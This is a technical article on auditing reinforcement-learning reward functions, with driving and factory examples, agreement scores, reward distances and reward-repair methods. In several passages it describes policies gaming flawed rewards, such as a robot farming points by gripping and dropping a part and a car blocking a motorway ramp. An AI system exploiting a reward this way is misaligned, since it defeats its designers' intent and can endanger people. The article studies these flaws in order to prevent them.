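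To find missing outcomes, the auditor needs a list of outcomes that wasn't derived from the reward formula. For driving, Knox and colleagues suggest progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, describe a way to build such a list for any task. The designer writes down every goal that comes to mind, asks why each one matters, then asks the same of each answer. For example, asking why "avoid traffic" matters can lead to "minimise time". These questions also help with the shaping check, since a term that matters only because it leads to something else is probably there to guide learning.

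Double counting is only a warning sign, because two reward terms can overlap for good reasons. A collision penalty and a repair bill both cover damage to the car, but the penalty also covers injuries and the bill also covers wear. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into parts and dropping the part that the repair bill already covers.

Shi and Knox propose a more systematic method, in which the designer maps which outcomes cause which others and drops an outcome from the reward if the reward already covers all its causes. But this could reverse corrections made in the shaping check. If a designer replaces collisions with speed because speed contributes to collisions, the reward no longer measures the outcome that matters.

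The version history matters because repeated tuning can fit a reward to one training algorithm. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* examines this problem. Knox and colleagues accept changing a reward after watching a policy only if the designer is adjusting a separate shaping reward, or if the behaviour has changed the designer's understanding of what the task requires. An auditor can check whether the history records one of these reasons for each change.

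### What the checks found in published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues and some from respected venues for automated driving. They arbitrarily chose ten for close study.

Thirteen of the 19 rewards clearly included shaping, and two more arguably did. One reward penalised changing lanes, which discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Another penalised having the turn signal on. Of the ten papers in the close study, eight used shaping, and none of the eight separated it from the true reward or guaranteed that it was harmless. The reviewers also judged that all ten rewards left out at least one of the eight outcomes on their list. All eight research teams that described their design process had used trial and error.

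For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They assumed everyone would prefer the parked car. They could estimate both cars' returns for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of the nine gave the crashing car the higher return. The table shows three of those seven and one of the two that passed. The table's first reward came with the CARLA simulator in 2017, CIRL is an urban driving method from 2018, and the other two are from Toromanoff and colleagues (2020) and Isele and colleagues (2018).

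| Reward | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CIRL | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Toromanoff and colleagues | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Isele and colleagues | −10.1 | −1.0 | 0.8 |

CIRL gives a car 600 points for each second at 60 km/h and subtracts 100 for hitting another vehicle, so the collision penalty equals the reward for a sixth of a second of driving at that speed. The CARLA reward, as Knox and colleagues reconstruct it, gives a car 1 point for each metre and subtracts 0.00002 points for total collision damage.

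The estimates involve some guesswork. When a paper didn't give a route's length, for instance, the reviewers usually assumed 1 km. But most of the gaps are so large that a different assumption would not change the order.

These ten rewards come from research published between 2017 and 2020, and one was for a racing game, so they don't show what robotaxi companies use now. No later study appears to have run all eight checks on newer rewards. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, looked for other ways to validate a driving reward and found no other comprehensive method. They did not apply the checks, but they describe similar faults in a partly overlapping set of papers, including nine rewards with no term for comfort.

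### How much risk a reward accepts

A reward function can score a crash below staying parked and still favour very dangerous driving, because driving carries only a chance of crashing. The *indifference point* is the crash probability at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return.

Suppose a share p of drives arrive safely and the rest end in a crash. Driving then has an average return of p × G_arrive + (1 − p) × G_crash, where each G is the return for that kind of drive. Setting this equal to G_parked and rearranging gives

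p ÷ (1 − p) = (G_parked − G_crash) ÷ (G_arrive − G_parked)

The left-hand side is the number of safe drives for each crash. If crashes happen halfway, each one adds another half trip, so the distance per collision at the indifference point is

(p ÷ (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the trip

A reward function might give 1 point per metre on a 10 km trip and deduct 100,000 points for a crash. Completing the trip scores 10,000, staying parked scores 0, and crashing halfway scores 5,000 − 100,000 = −95,000. Driving and staying parked therefore score the same on average when the car completes 95,000 ÷ 10,000 = 9.5 safe trips for each crash, or one crash every (9.5 + 0.5) × 10 = 100 km. A car that averages more than 100 km between crashes scores higher than a parked one.

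When the reward has only these two terms, the length of the trip and the place of the crash cancel out. If c is the reward for each kilometre and C is the penalty for a crash, the break-even rate is one collision per C ÷ c kilometres. Here that is one per 100,000 ÷ 1,000 = 100 kilometres. To accept no more than one collision per million kilometres, the penalty has to be at least 1,000 × 1,000,000, or a billion points.

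Even with the smaller penalty, avoiding a crash raises the car's return, so training favours avoiding every crash that the car can avoid without giving up other reward. A car trained this way therefore wouldn't necessarily crash every 100 km. The indifference point matters when the car has to give up reward to be safer. In thick fog, for example, a car following the best policy under the smaller penalty would set out on the 10 km trip whenever the chance of a crash was below 9.5 per cent. Under the billion-point penalty, it would stay parked unless the chance was below about 1 in 100,000.

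Under Isele and colleagues' reward, a car also loses points by staying parked. The car has to cross a junction, which takes about 4 seconds and 20 metres. It loses 0.01 points for each 0.2-second step and 10 for a collision, and gains 1 for getting across. A safe crossing therefore scores 0.8, a crash halfway across scores −10.1, and staying parked until the 20-second time limit scores −1. The indifference point between driving and staying parked is (−1 + 10.1) ÷ (0.8 + 1) = 5.06 safe crossings for each crash, or one collision every 0.11 km.

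The time limit affects this result. In the version of the task with blocked views, the limit is 60 seconds and a car that stays put loses 3 points. If the crossing still takes 4 seconds, the indifference point falls to one collision every 47 metres. A designer who lengthens the time limit to give the car more time to wait therefore makes the reward favour crossing over staying put at higher collision rates.

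None of the nine rewards required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. The strictest allowed about one collision per kilometre, around 2,000 times the drunk teenager's rate. In the published calculation for that reward, the printed return for the crash, −515.71, mistakenly omits the part of the penalty that depends on speed. Including that part gives a return of about −2,342, which leads to the published result.

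The same calculation gives a lenient indifference point for a more recent reward, Xiaomi's DriveRL from 2026. Without discounting, arriving scores 1.5, including 0.5 for reaching the goal, and crashing halfway scores 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. A parked car can earn at most 1 point, so this reward can pass the preference check. At that maximum, the indifference point is only (1 + 0.5) ÷ (1.5 − 1) = 3 safe drives for each crash. If a parked car earns less, even fewer safe drives are enough to offset each crash.

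### The objection that large penalties stop learning

A car crashes often early in training. If each crash loses a billion points, the best policy it can find may be to stay parked, which would keep it from learning to drive. A designer might therefore choose a mild penalty on purpose.

Knox and colleagues reply that the right penalty for learning depends on how well the car currently drives, but the definition of good driving shouldn't. They suggest either starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well or using a milder penalty as temporary shaping. For the shaping, the designer first sets the true penalty at a level that would be acceptable on a real road, then starts training with a much smaller one and raises it as the driving improves. Once the penalty reaches its true value, the shaping has ended and the best policy is the one for the true reward.

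This is a good answer in principle, but Knox and colleagues had not tested it and list an experimental demonstration as future work. The MILER researchers raised their penalties gradually, but that doesn't show that the method works with a billion-point penalty. Even a car that crashes once in 100,000 km would produce almost no examples of the event that dominates its return. An auditor should check the value at which the penalty stopped rising. If the designers stopped at 100,000 points because training collapsed, the indifference point is 100 km, regardless of the figure in the specification.

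*RLVP* (2026) offers some evidence that a penalty need not make a policy passive, although it studies an agent that issues commands, not a vehicle. Across five training runs, a penalty cut destructive actions by a factor of six compared with training on outcomes alone, and the agent issued more productive commands overall. *RLVP* recommends penalising a specific action that software can verify, rather than a lack of progress, and keeping the outcome reward as the main incentive. It also recommends giving credit for the safe alternative, which the policy should be able to reach early in training. In a car or factory, an auditor would have to check that credit as a shaping reward, because a policy might collect it repeatedly.

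The calculations so far ignore discounting, which Knox lists as a separate source of misalignment in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. Suppose the car drives at 10 metres per second and makes ten decisions a second, with a discount factor of 0.99. On the 10 km trip, the crash is 5,000 steps away when the car sets out, so a billion-point penalty is discounted to less than a trillionth of a point, while driving off is worth about 100. The penalty still makes the car brake when a crash is seconds away, but it has no effect on the decision to set out in fog. The auditor should therefore repeat the calculation with the training discount, starting when the policy takes the risk.

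### Setting a rate of exchange for a factory

The same test works for a plant if the designer can state what steam, throughput and bad product are worth relative to one another. Knox and colleagues suggest money as a common unit for driving rewards. They point out that even the risk of death has a price, since the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Prices are easier to find in a factory, where most outcomes already appear in the accounts.

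Suppose a distillation column makes 160 tonnes of product in an eight-hour shift. A tonne of good product earns 50, a tonne of steam costs 30, and a tonne of off-specification product earns nothing and costs 150 to reprocess. These prices are invented. The controller can run the column 10 per cent faster, but it may then overload and spoil half the shift's product.

| Shift | Good product | Off-specification product | Steam | Return |
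|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rate | 160 t | 0 t | 80 t | 5,600 |
| Faster, no problem | 176 t | 0 t | 90 t | 6,100 |
| Faster, column overloads | 88 t | 88 t | 90 t | −11,500 |

Here, running at the usual rate is the equivalent of staying parked. The indifference point is (5,600 + 11,500) ÷ (6,100 − 5,600) = 34.2 good shifts for each bad one. With three shifts a day, running faster earns more reward on average as long as the column overloads less than about once every 12 days.

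The auditor can then ask the plant manager how often an overload would be acceptable. If the answer is once in 90 days, the price of off-specification product would have to rise from 150 to about 1,480 a tonne to match. Either the price of 150 leaves something out, such as the loss of a customer, or the manager is more cautious than the costs justify. The calculation can't determine which, but it reveals the disagreement before training.

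If nobody can say how much of one outcome is worth giving up for another, the auditor can ask people to choose between pairs of constructed runs. Shi and Knox describe a way to do this for rewards that are weighted sums. Each choice rules out some combinations of weights, and an algorithm picks the next pair to rule out as many of the remaining combinations as possible. The runs don't have to come from records, so the auditor can ask about whichever trade-off is still uncertain.

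The earlier reward subtracted 1 point for each tonne of steam and 0.1 for each minute out of specification. To check these weights, the auditor asks whether the manager would rather use 3 extra tonnes of steam or let the product drift out of specification for 20 minutes. If the manager chooses the steam, the penalty for each minute must be more than 3 ÷ 20 = 0.15 points, so 0.1 is too low. If the manager would accept 10 minutes of drift to save the same steam, the penalty must be less than 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3 points. Together, these two answers put the penalty between 0.15 and 0.3 points per minute.

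### Pairs of runs that expose common flaws

In the most useful pairs, one run is clearly better than the other. One example is a car that drives towards its goal and a car that drives equally far in the opposite direction. Abouelazm and colleagues warn that rewards for speed or distance travelled can give both the same score. Another example is a car that waits behind a stationary obstacle and a car that drives into it. Penalties at every step can give the collision a higher score, as they did for the distance-keeping car.

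Some flaws appear only when the auditor compares whole sets of runs. Knox and colleagues describe a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway, and another that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. If the reward is the share of the route covered, both services earn the same average, although most passengers would much prefer the second. A factory reward based on how far a robot pushes in each connector has the same flaw. A robot that inserts every connector halfway makes no working connections, but it scores as well as one that fully inserts half of them and leaves the rest untouched.

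If a reward function gives the worse of two runs a higher return, it is flawed, but it is hard to tell from the ranking alone how much harm the flaw will do. The difference between the two returns helps a little, as does knowing how easily a policy could produce the worse run.

### Testing the reward code

The code that computes the reward may not match the formula in the specification. Programmers check for this with *unit tests*, small programs that feed fixed inputs to a piece of code and compare the result with an answer calculated by hand. The tests below are for a column reward that subtracts 1 point for each tonne of steam and 0.2 for each minute in which impurity exceeds 2 per cent. Each test covers one minute in which the column uses 100 kilograms of steam.

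| Impurity reading | Correct result | Wrong result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | −0.1 | −100 | The code reads kilograms as tonnes |
| 2.0% | −0.1 | −0.3 | The code penalises the limit itself |
| 2.1% | −0.3 | −0.1 | The comparison is the wrong way round |
| Missing | An error | −0.1 | The code treats a missing reading as zero impurity |

This kind of test would also have shown which version of the closing-speed penalty Jiang and colleagues used. The tester would input a state in which one car is close behind another and gaining on it, then check whether the penalty appeared.

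The readings of 2.0 per cent and "missing" are *boundary tests*, which check inputs where the formula changes or stops making sense. The auditor should also try a speed of zero, a full tank, the last step of a run and a radar that detects no vehicle. The distance-keeping car that could escape its penalties by falling out of radar range would fail the radar test. Plotting each term over its whole range can reveal more problems. A 2019 driving reward in Knox and colleagues' survey gives a car the smaller of v and 10 − v, where v is its speed in metres per second. The term was meant to penalise driving too fast, but a plot shows that it peaks at 18 km/h and gives a car at 36 km/h the same score as a parked one.

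Other tests don't need an exact answer. The auditor can generate thousands of random inputs and check that raising the impurity never raises the reward. The auditor can also calculate the return of one recorded drive twice, with time steps of 0.1 and 0.2 seconds. If the reward is meant to measure the drive rather than the number of steps, the two undiscounted returns should be nearly equal.

### Searching for cycles that pay

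If a sequence of actions earns points, produces nothing useful and returns the machine to where it started, a policy can exploit it by repeating it. A one-time bonus doesn't build up in this way, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of rewards written by language models, points out that it can still change which of two runs scores higher.

Suppose an assembly robot gains 1 point for gripping a part and 10 for fitting it, which ends the run. It loses 0.2 points for dropping the part and 0.1 for every second. Gripping and fitting the part takes 6 seconds and scores 10.4. Gripping and dropping it takes 4 seconds and scores 1 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.4. In a 60-second run, the robot can repeat this grip-and-drop cycle 13 times before fitting the part, for a total of 15.6 points. The best policy spends most of the minute picking up the part and dropping it. A test that checked only whether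 the robot eventually fitted the part would pass every time. If dropping the part loses 1 point instead, each cycle scores −0.4, so repeating it lowers the total.

To search for such cycles, the auditor can represent the task as a network in which each point is a state and each arrow is an action with its reward. Standard algorithms can then find any cycle with a positive total reward. Without discounting, a potential-based bonus adds up to zero around every cycle, so a nonzero total shows that the bonus isn't potential-based.

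A car or a column has too many states for a complete network, so the auditor can use a coarser one, or search recorded runs for two moments when the machine was in almost the same state and add up the reward between them. A positive total isn't always a fault, because a column that returns to the same temperatures and levels after an hour may have made 20 tonnes of good product in the meantime. The auditor should look for loops with a positive total but no useful output.

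### What these checks miss

The main weakness of a preference check is that an auditor can test only the runs that someone thinks of. In the motorway merge, one line of arithmetic would have shown that the reward for average speed fails the check, but someone would first have had to imagine a car that stops on the ramp for good. Similarly, the designers of the Tartu reward would have had to imagine a car that drives around a stop line through the oncoming lane.

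Abouelazm and colleagues consider it impractical to check by hand whether a driving reward encourages unwanted behaviour. They suggest building an automatic check on existing software that generates dangerous traffic situations. The software would supply situations that people overlook, but it usually searches for those in which a particular policy fails. To find faults in the reward, the check also has to search for bad driving that scores well.

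The checks also assume that the formula's inputs are accurate. If the analyser has drifted, a column reward can pass every unit test and still give the maximum reward to impure product. The checks cannot show whether training will find the best policy, or whether the policy will learn the intended goal from a correct reward.

These checks are harder to apply to a reward model that scores camera images. Knox and colleagues point out that nearly all of them work regardless of how the designers obtained the reward, but a neural network has no list of terms to check for omissions or double counting. The auditor can still compare the scores of two runs. To score an invented crash, a written formula needs only a speed and a distance, whereas an image-based model needs realistic pictures of the crash, and any flaw in them may affect the score.

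## Comparing the reward with human judgement

Comparing a constructed pair of runs, such as one where the car crashes and one where it stays parked, tests for one flaw that the auditor already suspects. To test how well a reward ranks behaviour in general, the auditor can ask people who know the task to rank a varied set of runs. The auditor then ranks the same runs by their returns and counts how often the two rankings agree.

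### A score for agreement

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this count into a score called the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. It requires human comparisons, the reward function and the discount factor, but no trained policy. For each pair of runs that people compared, the auditor checks which one has the higher return. The coefficient is

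(P − Q) ÷ √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

This formula is Kendall's tau-b, which ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. P is the number of pairs that the reward and the people rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the human ranking.

Five runs make 10 pairs. If the reward ranks 8 pairs the same way people do and 2 the opposite way, the coefficient is (8 − 2) ÷ √(10 × 10) = 0.6. Without ties, 0.6 means 80 per cent agreement, and 0 means the reward does no better than a coin toss. If the reward instead gave equal returns to both runs in 2 of the 8 matching pairs, the coefficient would fall to (6 − 2) ÷ √(10 × 8) = 0.45.

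People can also rank options with uncertain outcomes. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a safe drive scores 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A car that arrives safely nine times out of ten and otherwise crashes averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above the parked car. Most people would rank it below. These four options form six pairs, and the reward's ranking matches theirs on the other five, for a coefficient of (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67.

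### What the score changed for designers

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning, using a version of the food-and-water grid from *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. Participants saw a domain expert's ranking of 12 runs and repeatedly chose which of two rewards matched it better. Each participant worked under all three conditions in the table. A choice counted as correct if policies trained on the chosen reward did better at the task.

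| Information besides the two rewards and the ranking | Right choices | Workload, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 3.19 |
| Coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| Coefficient and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

Without the coefficient, 55 per cent of the participants did no better than guessing. But the "domain expert" was the task's own measure of success, the number of steps without hunger, which also determined the right choice. The study therefore tested whether designers can use a correct ranking, not whether experts can supply one. The rewards were also easy to tell apart by their results. In 11 of the 12 pairs, policies trained on the worse reward avoided hunger on average for only one or two of 200 steps.

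Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. Eleven practitioners had to choose eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander, which should touch down between two flags. This time the expert was a person, one of the researchers, who had compared 148 pairs of video clips. Participants saw 15 of these pairs, along with the return that their current weights gave the run in each clip. Six participants also saw the coefficient.

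Policies trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts for the group with the coefficient and 20 per cent for the group without it. The first group also reported a 30 per cent lower workload. The difference in landings was statistically significant but depends on very few people. The group without the coefficient had five participants and a standard error of 20 percentage points, as large as its landing rate. If that error measures the spread between participants, one person's reward must have worked nearly every time and the other four hardly ever.

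Participants who had the coefficient still changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others. Their rewards also fell well short of the lander's standard reward, which succeeded every time.

### Choosing the runs

If all the runs are ordinary, the coefficient can't show how the reward scores unusual behaviour. Muslimani and colleagues recommend using different kinds of runs, such as those from human drivers and from policies partly trained on different rewards. For the grid, they took four runs each from poor, middling and good policies.

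They also checked how many runs are enough by scoring 54 rewards on small samples and on a set of 1,200 runs. The average correlation with scores from the full set was 0.83 for 12 runs, 0.93 for 25 and 0.98 for 100. A car or a distillation column can fail in many more ways than a program on a 4 × 4 grid, so it probably needs a larger sample.

The two runs in a pair should start from the same state, because a potential-based bonus changes a run's return by −Φ(s₀). If the potential is minus the distance to the goal in kilometres, a drive that starts 10 km away gains 10 points and one that starts 2 km away gains 2, so the bonus can change which drive has the higher return.

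A random sample will almost never include rare dangerous runs. If one drive in 10,000 ends in a severe accident, a random sample of 25 has about a 0.25 per cent chance of containing one, so the auditor has to add such runs on purpose. These can come from incident records or from simulations of a near miss in which the other driver reacts half a second later. Training policies on deliberately flawed rewards can also produce examples of skilful misbehaviour, such as a car that blocks a motorway ramp. The people ranking the runs need to see the consequences too, and a video from the front of the blocking car wouldn't show the queue behind it.

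### How a high score can hide a severe accident

With many runs, the coefficient can be high even if the reward misranks an accident, because every pair of runs counts equally. Suppose people rank n runs and put a fatal crash last, while the reward puts the crash first and ranks the other runs as people do. The reward then misorders n − 1 of the n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so the coefficient is 1 − 4/n.

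| Number of runs | Coefficient when the reward ranks the fatal crash best |
|---|---|
| 12 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.96 |

A policy trained on this reward would choose the crash over any other run, yet the coefficient rises as the auditor adds more ordinary runs. If the reward ranks the crash only one place too high, above a drive that merely arrives late, the coefficient for 25 runs is 0.993. A reward that always ranks the crash last but orders the other 24 runs no better than chance is much less dangerous, but its coefficient would average only 0.08.

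The auditor should therefore list every pair in which the more severe outcome receives the higher reward, and treat each as a fault whatever the overall score. For the remaining pairs, the coefficient is a reasonable summary.

The same problem can affect a reward trained to maximise the coefficient. In the lunar lander study, Muslimani and colleagues also developed a smooth version of the coefficient that a training algorithm can use. It averages y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)) over all pairs, where G₁ and G₂ are the two returns, α sets the sensitivity, and y is 1 if people prefer the first run and −1 if they prefer the second. Because tanh is nearly flat for large differences, a pair that the reward ranks wrongly by a large margin has almost no influence on training. Muslimani and colleagues see this as protection against mistaken labels. But a correctly labelled pair has just as little influence when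 the reward scores an accident far too high, so training may leave that error uncorrected.

### Whose ranking to use

A high coefficient means only that the reward agrees with whoever ranked the runs. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, Muslimani and colleagues used the smooth version to learn one reward from comparisons that favoured aggressive driving and another from comparisons that favoured timid driving. The aggressive reward gave collisions almost no weight, while the timid one penalised them at 2.4, nearly five times the game's default of 0.5. Policies trained on these rewards drove accordingly, so the method reproduced both preferences quite well, but it could not determine which one a carmaker should want.

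In a plant, operators know which runs are hard to recover from, and maintenance staff know what wears out the valves. Passengers can judge a car's comfort, but they may not notice a near miss that a safety engineer would spot. Each group should rank the runs separately, without seeing the returns. Asking each person to compare a few of the same pairs again later shows how consistent they are.

The formula also measures agreement between two groups. If operators and safety engineers agree on 8 of 10 pairs, a reward that matches the operators perfectly scores 0.6 with the engineers. Before choosing between the groups, the auditor should find out why they disagree. An operator may prefer a hot run because it saves steam, without knowing that it clogs the heat exchanger within two months. Once the operator sees the cleaning costs, the disagreement may disappear.

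When the groups know the same facts but value them differently, a majority vote can set a target that no reward can match. Suppose three groups rank three column runs: one saves steam, one is gentle on the valves and one makes an especially pure product.

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy managers | Steam-saving | Gentle | Pure |
| Maintenance staff | Gentle | Pure | Steam-saving |
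| Quality inspectors | Pure | Steam-saving | Gentle |

Two of the three groups prefer the steam-saving run to the gentle one, two prefer the gentle run to the pure one, and two prefer the pure run to the steam-saving one. These majority preferences form a cycle, even though each group's own preferences are consistent. A reward must rank the runs in a single order, so it can match at most two of the three majorities, which gives a coefficient of 0.33.

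Muslimani and colleagues assume consistent preferences and leave reconciling several experts to future work. In the meantime, an auditor can report a separate coefficient for each group and require the reward to match the groups' shared preference on every pair where they all agree. The owner then has to decide the disputed pairs and give reasons, which is especially important when the group that would bear the risk is in the minority.

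### Distances between two reward functions

When engineers change a reward, they may want to know whether the new version still ranks behaviour as the old one did. They can't tell by subtracting one formula from the other, because doubling every reward or adding a potential-based bonus changes the numbers without changing the best policy. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) proposed a distance called EPIC that ignores both changes.

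EPIC first removes any potential-based bonus. Let M(s) be the average reward for taking a random action in state s and landing in a random next state, and let M̄ be the average of M over random states. The calculation replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γM(s′) − M(s) − γM̄

If the reward contains a bonus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and m is the average potential, the bonus contributes these four amounts to C:

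[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + [γ²m − γΦ(s′)] + [Φ(s) − γm] + [γm − γ²m] = 0

The second step is to calculate the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a chosen set of transitions. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so it doesn't matter whether a reward is measured in points or euros. The distance is √((1 − ρ) ÷ 2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

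Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance between two rewards limits how much return is lost by optimising one when the other is the true reward. The limit holds whatever the machine's dynamics, but it loosens if the optimised policies often make transitions that are rare in the set used to measure the distance.

EPIC's random next states also include impossible ones, such as a car that jumps from a motorway to a garage. A learned reward model can give almost any score to such a transition. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2022) introduced DARD, which instead draws the next states from a model of how the machine moves. In the paper's experiments with learned rewards, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies better than EPIC did. However, DARD needs a good model of the machine, and the evidence for it is experimental,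 without a proven limit on lost return.

STARC, a family of distances between reward functions from Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2024), also accounts for the machine's dynamics and has stronger guarantees. One version replaces each reward with the action's *advantage*, which is how much more return the action brings than the average action under a fixed policy. It then divides each of the two sets of advantages by its overall size and measures the distance between them.

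The loop of states A, B and C from the discussion of shaping rewards is a small example. The only choice is at C, where the policy can enter the goal or go back to A. The fixed policy takes each option with probability 1/2.

| Reward | Return for entering the goal | Return for going back | Advantage favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 10.0 | 9.4 | The goal, by 0.6 |
| Potential-based bonus | 11.0 | 10.4 | The goal, by 0.6 |
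| Bonus of 1 for getting closer | 11.0 | 14.2 | Going back, by 3.2 |

The first two rewards have the same advantages, so the distance between them is 0. The third has advantages of the opposite sign, and after the division by size it is as far from the others as possible. With more choices, the distance can take values in between.

The STARC guarantee covers any two policies, not just the best ones. If the proxy reward ranks a new policy at least as high as the old one, switching can lower the true return, as a share of its full range, by at most a constant times the distance between the proxy and true rewards. There is also a lower bound, so a large distance means some such switch would cause a proportionate loss. The constants depend on the environment, and calculating the distance for a real car would require a good deal of estimation.

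All three distances need a second reward function to compare with, and no one has a formula for the intended objective. They are still useful for comparing a rewritten reward with its predecessor, or a learned reward model with the written formula it replaces, but a distance of 0 from a flawed predecessor means the flaw is still there.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a method of the same name that treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the settings the designer had in mind, rather than taking it literally. A possible true objective becomes more probable if the written reward would have been a good choice for it in those settings. The written reward is not evidence of what the designer wanted in situations that never came up in those settings.

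Suppose a designer wrote a driving reward with no penalty for driving along tram tracks. A route over the tracks saves 2 points, and the true penalty for using it is either 0 or 10 points, with equal probability at first. If the test map had no tracks, rewards with and without a track penalty would have produced the same driving. Leaving out the penalty is then no evidence about whether the tracks matter, and the probability that they do stays at 50 per cent.

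If the map did have tracks, a reward without the penalty would send the car over them. The method assumes that designers choose a reward with a probability proportional to e^(β × true return), where β measures how reliably they choose well. In this example, β is 0.5 and the designer chose between a reward without the penalty and one whose penalty keeps the car off the tracks. Leaving out the penalty yields a true return of 2 − 10 = −8 if the tracks matter to the designer and 2 if they don't, while including it yields 0 in either case. The designer would therefore leave it out with probability e⁻⁴ ÷ (e⁻⁴ + 1), or 1.8 per cent, if the tracks matter, and e¹ ÷ (e¹ + 1), or 73 per cent, if they don't. If the designer left it out, the probability that the tracks matter falls to 1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 73.1), or 2.4 per cent.

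A cautious controller can use these probabilities to avoid the tracks in the first case and cross them in the second. An auditor can use the same idea without the mathematics. If the design notes record which settings the designers considered, the auditor can identify situations where nobody thought about what the reward would favour.

The method has two limits. It accounts for uncertainty only about features that someone has listed, so a controller that cannot detect tram tracks won't avoid them. It also assumes that the written reward worked well in the designer's own settings. The average-speed reward for the motorway merge failed in those settings, so applying the method to it would lead to the wrong conclusion.

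### Repairing a reward with comparisons

The method that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues published in October 2025 can start from a reward that already fails. It keeps the written formula and adds a correction:

repaired reward = written reward + g(s, a, s′)

The correction g is a neural network trained on human comparisons. In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward and runs both this policy and a reference policy. People compare pairs of runs, one from each policy. The network learns to correct the reward's wrong rankings of these pairs, and the next round starts with the corrected reward.

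When the written reward ranks two runs wrongly, the method can either raise the better run's score or lower the worse run's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favour lowering the worse run's score, because reward hacking usually exploits behaviour that scores too high. They also discourage changes to runs that the written reward already ranked correctly. Both preferences weaken as the number of comparisons grows.

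In one gridworld, a robot had to water all the tomatoes, but the reference policy watered only a few. With ordinary preference learning, the correction raised the score of everything the reference policy did, so the new policy copied it and never explored the rest of the garden. Lowering the score of the bad behaviour instead left the robot free to try the other tomatoes.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on this gridworld and on the motorway merge, the epidemic and the blood-sugar task.

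| Task | Comparisons in each round | Result after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato garden | 361 | Better than every alternative |
| Motorway merge | 361 | Level with learning a reward from scratch |
| Blood sugar | 1,521 | Better than every alternative |
| Epidemic | 6,241 | Better than every alternative |

The alternatives included learning a reward entirely from comparisons, repairing the written reward in other ways, and keeping the policy close to the reference policy without changing the reward. With more rounds, the method matched or beat all of them in every task, and its policies outperformed the reference policy. It still did better than the alternatives when the reference policy was randomly initialised. However, each average comes from only three training runs.

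The researchers simulated people's answers from the true reward, with some random errors, so they didn't test whether people can judge such runs. The number of comparisons is also a practical obstacle. One round of the epidemic task has 6,241 pairs, which would take 104 hours to compare at a minute each. The pairs come from 158 runs, so asking people to rank the runs would take much less work, if their rankings are consistent.

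The researchers prove that once the policy stops changing from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that people answer without error and compare every pair of runs that the two policies can produce. The final policy may still not be the best one. If the written reward scores the best behaviour too low, the policy may never try it, so people would never compare it with other behaviour.

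A repaired reward can still fail under further optimisation. When the researchers trained policies for longer on the final rewards, performance held up in the traffic and epidemic tasks but eventually deteriorated in the blood-sugar task. The auditor also has to repeat the checks on constructed runs and severe accidents after each repair.

### Specifying a reward before the machine runs

Repairing a reward requires a policy to misbehave first, at least in a simulator. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, September 2026) proposes a way to learn a reward without running the machine at all. Two language models, one playing the stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discuss the task and write a short list of measurable features as program code, with a plausible range for each. The method then invents runs by choosing a total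 for every feature, such as 12 minutes out of specification and 80 tonnes of steam. A person or a language model compares pairs of runs that differ from each other in at most two features, and an algorithm finds feature weights that fit these comparisons.

The experiments used the traffic, epidemic and blood-sugar tasks, with two target rewards for each. In the most realistic test, a language model made the comparisons after reading the kind of description a careful stakeholder might write. The alternative was to have a model write the reward directly from the same description. The table gives the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient with four of the six target rewards.

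| Target reward | Written directly | Learned from imagined runs |
|---|---|---|
| Blood sugar, health | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Blood sugar, cost and risk of death | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Epidemic, without political cost | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Traffic, average speed | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The gain for the patient's health is large. But the method did worse than direct writing on the traffic reward that combines speed with collisions, safe gaps and smooth driving, and direct writing itself scored only 0.27. Of the six rewards, this one is the closest to what a carmaker would need. Both approaches did very well on the other traffic reward, average speed, but that is the flawed reward that led cars to block the ramp, so a high coefficient on it means that the method reproduced the flaw.

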